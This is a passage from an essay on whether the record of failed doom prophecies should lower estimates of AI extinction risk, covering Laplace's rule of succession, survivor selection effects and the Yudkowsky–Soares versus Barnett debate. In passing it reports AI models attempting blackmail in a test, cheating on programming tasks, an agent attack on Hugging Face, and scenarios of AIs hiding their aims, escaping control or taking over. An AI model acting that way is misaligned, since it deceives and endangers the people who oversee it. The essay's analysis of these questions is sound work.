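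An important difference between these predictions is how confident they are. Trotsky scored badly because he called so many things inevitable. The same criticism may apply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't apply to someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate may be too high, but it is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive.

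Trotsky also wanted the revolution he predicted, which gave him a reason to see signs of it. People who fear extinction don't want it, so wishful thinking can't explain their forecasts in the same way. But fear can distort judgment too, and someone who has spent a career on a danger may find it hard to admit it was small.

Both traditions also include modest forecasts and bold ones. The Charnel-House quotes a statement that it is ridiculous to claim "exact prediction" where living forces are in conflict, and that the task is to separate the most likely possibilities from the rest. People who write AI scenarios say much the same. Readers of both tend to remember the bolder forecasts.

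Some of today's Trotskyists do not see themselves in the people who warn about AI. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, an article for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organization, Wittekindt (2026) argues that today's AI technology cannot improve itself without limit, because AI models get their abilities from knowledge people have already written down and many bottlenecks slow their progress. But people seem to notice an undated prophecy more easily when it is someone else's. The same article describes capitalism as being in "its period of senile decay", 88 years after Trotsky's movement announced capitalism's death agony.

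Trotsky is only one example, and someone who wanted the opposite lesson could compare AI researchers with Yandell Henderson, who correctly warned about leaded petrol. The comparison with Trotsky can help us look for mistakes, but we can't use it to work out how much to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Which failures belong on the list

There is little sign that anyone expected trains or electricity to end the world, so neither belongs on a list of failed predictions of extinction. The investor Sarah Guo suggested otherwise in 2024, when she said that people had considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. People did have other fears about both inventions. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking of railway carriages might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in front of a crowd in 1889.

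In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked a court in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists reviewed the question and agreed there was no danger. AI is different because some of the field's leading researchers are giving the warnings themselves.

A warning is evidence of danger only if the people giving it would be less likely to do so when there is no danger, so it matters who they are. Suppose we initially put the chance of a danger at 1%. If experts would sound the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, their alarm should raise our estimate to 2.9%. If they would sound it 90% of the time either way, our estimate should stay at 1%. A history of false alarms is therefore a reason to give a new alarm less weight, but it doesn't make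 the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone spoke. Experts including Ehrlich and Carl Sagan have raised false alarms before, so the chance that experts would warn about AI even if there were no danger could be higher than 30%.

Critics also say that AI researchers have raised false alarms about AI itself, but they seldom cite a prediction of catastrophe whose date has passed. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, it was worried about fake news and other misuse, not extinction. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

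The accusation does have some basis. Yudkowsky put a date on his early forecast about nanotechnology, and that date passed. Some campaigners have also demanded strict controls on models no more powerful than ones the public was already using without catastrophe. Those demands weren't predictions of disaster, but people understandably remember them that way.

Others reply that many of the alarmists people now laugh at were right. Socrates, in Plato's telling, feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite a long poem. English hand-loom weavers feared that machines would ruin them, and their wages did collapse. These examples show that "the world is still here" is a poor answer to somebody who predicted a smaller harm. But they are as hand-picked as the lists of failures, and they are weak evidence about warnings of extinction, which neither Socrates nor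 the weavers predicted.

When a warning gives a disaster a low probability, the disaster usually won't happen, even if the probability is accurate. Suppose ten people each warn of an unrelated disaster, and each disaster has a 10% chance of happening. There is a 35% chance that none of them will happen. Ten false alarms are therefore unsurprising if the forecasters said 10%, but strong evidence against them if they said 95%. With fifty such warnings, the chance that nothing happens is only 0.5%, so a long enough list of false alarms would count even against forecasters who said 10%.

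### The rule of succession

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose a certain type of warning comes true with an unknown frequency *p*, and that before seeing any cases we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *N* warnings have all failed, the chance of that result for a given *p* is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, weighted by how well each one explains the failures, gives the chance that the next warning will come true:

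Chance = 1/(*N* + 2)

By this rule, the next prediction has an 8.3% chance of coming true after ten failures and a 1.9% chance after fifty. So even fifty failures would not reduce the chance to almost nothing. The 1.9% figure is about five times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI.

The figure depends on how we count the failures. Landau-Taylor's history includes eight popular fears that preceded the fear of AI: ever more destructive war, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and global warming. He also names five fears that never became popular, such as self-replicating nanomachines and accidents in particle accelerators.

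| How to count | Failures | Chance that the next one comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad fears, of weapons and of industry | 2 | 25% |
| Landau-Taylor's eight popular fears | 8 | 10% |
| Those eight and the five less popular ones | 13 | 6.7% |
| A thousand religious prophecies | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last row may look unfair to people who warn about AI. The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick explains why in *The collapse of complex societies*, where he sees a big difference between predicting the apocalypse without any basis and arguing that it follows from particular human decisions. A sceptic can reply that *The Limits to Growth*, which Butterick puts in the second group, hasn't been proved right either.

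Someone who fears AI could choose a different list. When humans spread to new continents, many of the large animals there died out. If we treat AI as a more capable species meeting a weaker one, the record looks very bad for the weaker one. This comparison may be no better than the one with failed prophecies, since people build AI to be useful to them and those animals had no such influence over humans, but the rule of succession gives us no way to choose between the lists.

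Several of Landau-Taylor's eight cases also haven't failed. Nuclear winter requires a nuclear war, which hasn't happened, and the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* runs until 2072. The record on global warming is mixed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 and found that 10 closely matched what happened, but the wilder claims about an uninhabitable planet have no such support. Removing the open and untested cases would leave fewer failures to learn from.

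The rule also makes the strange assumption that the first warning of extinction has a 50% chance of coming true. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, roughly halves the rule's estimates, to 4.5% after ten failures and 1% after fifty. Someone who starts out thinking that about one such warning in a thousand comes true will hardly change their mind after fifty failures. The rule is therefore useful mainly for checking whether someone who cites the record has drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

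Most people who use the record of past failures do so to discount an argument they find convincing. For example, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* puts the probability of doom at 42.22% when the argument is judged on its own. Allowing for the possibility that the argument is wrong lowers this to 17.42%, which divides the odds by about 3.5. An earlier version of the calculation cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. Most of the rise in the final estimate since then came from the change of method rather than from new evidence about AI, so the two decimal places are hard to take seriously.

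### Why survivors see a clean record

No record can include the extinction of the people who wrote it. To see how much this observation selection effect matters, suppose humanity has invented ten potentially deadly technologies. We start with two theories that we consider equally likely: either such technologies are fairly safe and each has a 1% chance of wiping us out, or they are dangerous and each has a 20% chance.

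The chance of surviving all ten technologies is 90% if they are fairly safe and 11% if they are dangerous. An ordinary calculation would therefore raise our confidence that technologies are fairly safe from 50% to 89%. But survivors have a 100% chance of finding no extinction in their past, however dangerous the technologies were, so on this view our confidence should stay at 50%.

Critics think this throws away real evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a condemned man who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could never have found himself dead, but he should still be surprised to be alive, and he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The philosopher Teruji Thomas also argues that the selection effect doesn't bias our estimates of the risk.

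The two sides are asking different questions. Of a thousand planets like ours, about 904 would survive all ten technologies if the technologies were fairly safe, and about 107 if they were dangerous. One question is what the survivors see. They all see a clean record in either case, so the record tells us nothing about the danger. The other question is how likely a planet like ours was to survive at all, and on that reading our survival is evidence of safety, by a ratio of 904 to 107. Leslie's story makes the second question seem more natural, but philosophers have not settled which one to ask.

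We can avoid much of the dispute by looking at disasters that leave survivors. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave billions to write about it. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few disasters of that size, but there haven't been any. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. Landau-Taylor estimates it killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. He thinks new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused fewer than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War.

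The selection effect can't explain the absence of these lesser collapses, so their absence is fairly good evidence that past technologies, on average, have not been close to ending civilisation. It tells us less about AI if Nick Bostrom was right that a capable system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, because there might then be no medium-sized disaster to warn us. A clumsier system would cause smaller accidents first, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI can at least cause visible trouble before it can do anything worse.

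### What would count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can test the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They think this is a deeper problem for the case for doom than its resemblance to earlier prophecies, and they call the theory closer to theology than to science. They have an interest in the question, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world.

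Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that AI trained with anything like current methods will have goals very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a love of ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly. They therefore expect AI to resemble what its developers train it to be much more closely than humans resemble what evolution selected for.

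Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this proves little, because a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office. That is possible, they say, but there is no reason to believe it without specific evidence.

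S.K., who answered the essay almost line by line, makes the best reply to this argument. S.K. argues that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. We would therefore expect AIs to behave well now whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares are right. This is a fair defence, but it also means that we can't test the most important part of their theory by watching how today's chatbots treat their users.

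The two sides also disagree about what bad behaviour by AI shows. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they consider evidence of alien drives. One AI model tried blackmail in a test, another regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person. S.K. replies that some AI behaviour is stranger, such as the spiral-obsessed persona that one version of ChatGPT developed. He adds that humanlike drives would be little comfort, given how hard it was to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism.

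If seeing something would make a theory more likely, failing to see it must make the theory less likely. Suppose a believer gives the theory a 50% chance, and expects serious misbehaviour with a probability of 90% if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour should raise the estimate to 60%, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to 20%. A believer who counts misbehaviour as proof and dismisses good behaviour as an act breaks this rule. Barnett and colleagues also come close to breaking it, since they count good behaviour against the theory but explain bad behaviour as human.

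The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after their essay. It fits what Yudkowsky and Soares feared, but Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks. The agents were apparently trying to understand how a test scored them. The attack therefore gives little reason to prefer either view, although it is some evidence against the claim that AI has become more controllable with each version.

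Barnett and colleagues make a prediction that later events could contradict. They expect AI to spend a long time in a middle stage, where it can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world. They place Microsoft in that stage, because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer humanity. They say developers will find and fix problems during this stage, as they have so far. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers will still get only one try at the final step, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on one that is strong enough to take over.

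Believers and sceptics could therefore each name results in advance that would change their minds. The table suggests some.

| | Evidence against a believer | Evidence against a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unauthorised actions become rarer over several generations of more capable models | They become more serious although developers try to stop them |
| Opportunity | Outside testers agree that an AI could escape, and for years it doesn't try | An AI hides its aims from its developers for months |
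| Understanding | Researchers can read a model's goals from its inner workings and predict its behaviour in new situations | Fixes that worked on one model keep failing on the next |
| Pace | Companies spend years failing to automate AI research | AI takes over the research, and progress becomes much faster |

None of these results would settle the question, and a determined believer could say that an AI that doesn't escape is waiting for a better chance. But if someone says this after every good result, evidence can no longer affect their claim.

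People also need to say which outcome they mean. *Varieties of doom* points out that "doom" covers several outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. People who stop believing in one often start worrying about another, so arguments seldom change their minds. Someone who predicts extinction shouldn't get credit if AI causes mass unemployment instead.

Sceptics can be just as vague. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport states that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. This claim would be a good test of his views if he added a date and a definition. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* asks readers to save the essay until the bubble bursts, in the hope that the crash will make them reconsider their beliefs. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, and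 it might slow AI down. But it would be little evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, just as the crash of 2000 didn't show that the internet was unimportant.

Some people who worry about AI say it will be fair to accuse them of crying wolf if no AI able to overpower humanity has appeared by about 2035. Yudkowsky generally refuses to give dates, but in 2017 he made a bet with Bryan Caplan. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world, Caplan paid him $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. At an interest rate of 3% above inflation, Yudkowsky's side of the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of doom by then above about 27%. If Yudkowsky has to pay, that will count against predictions that doom would come soon, but not against his claim about what will happen if somebody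 builds superintelligence later.
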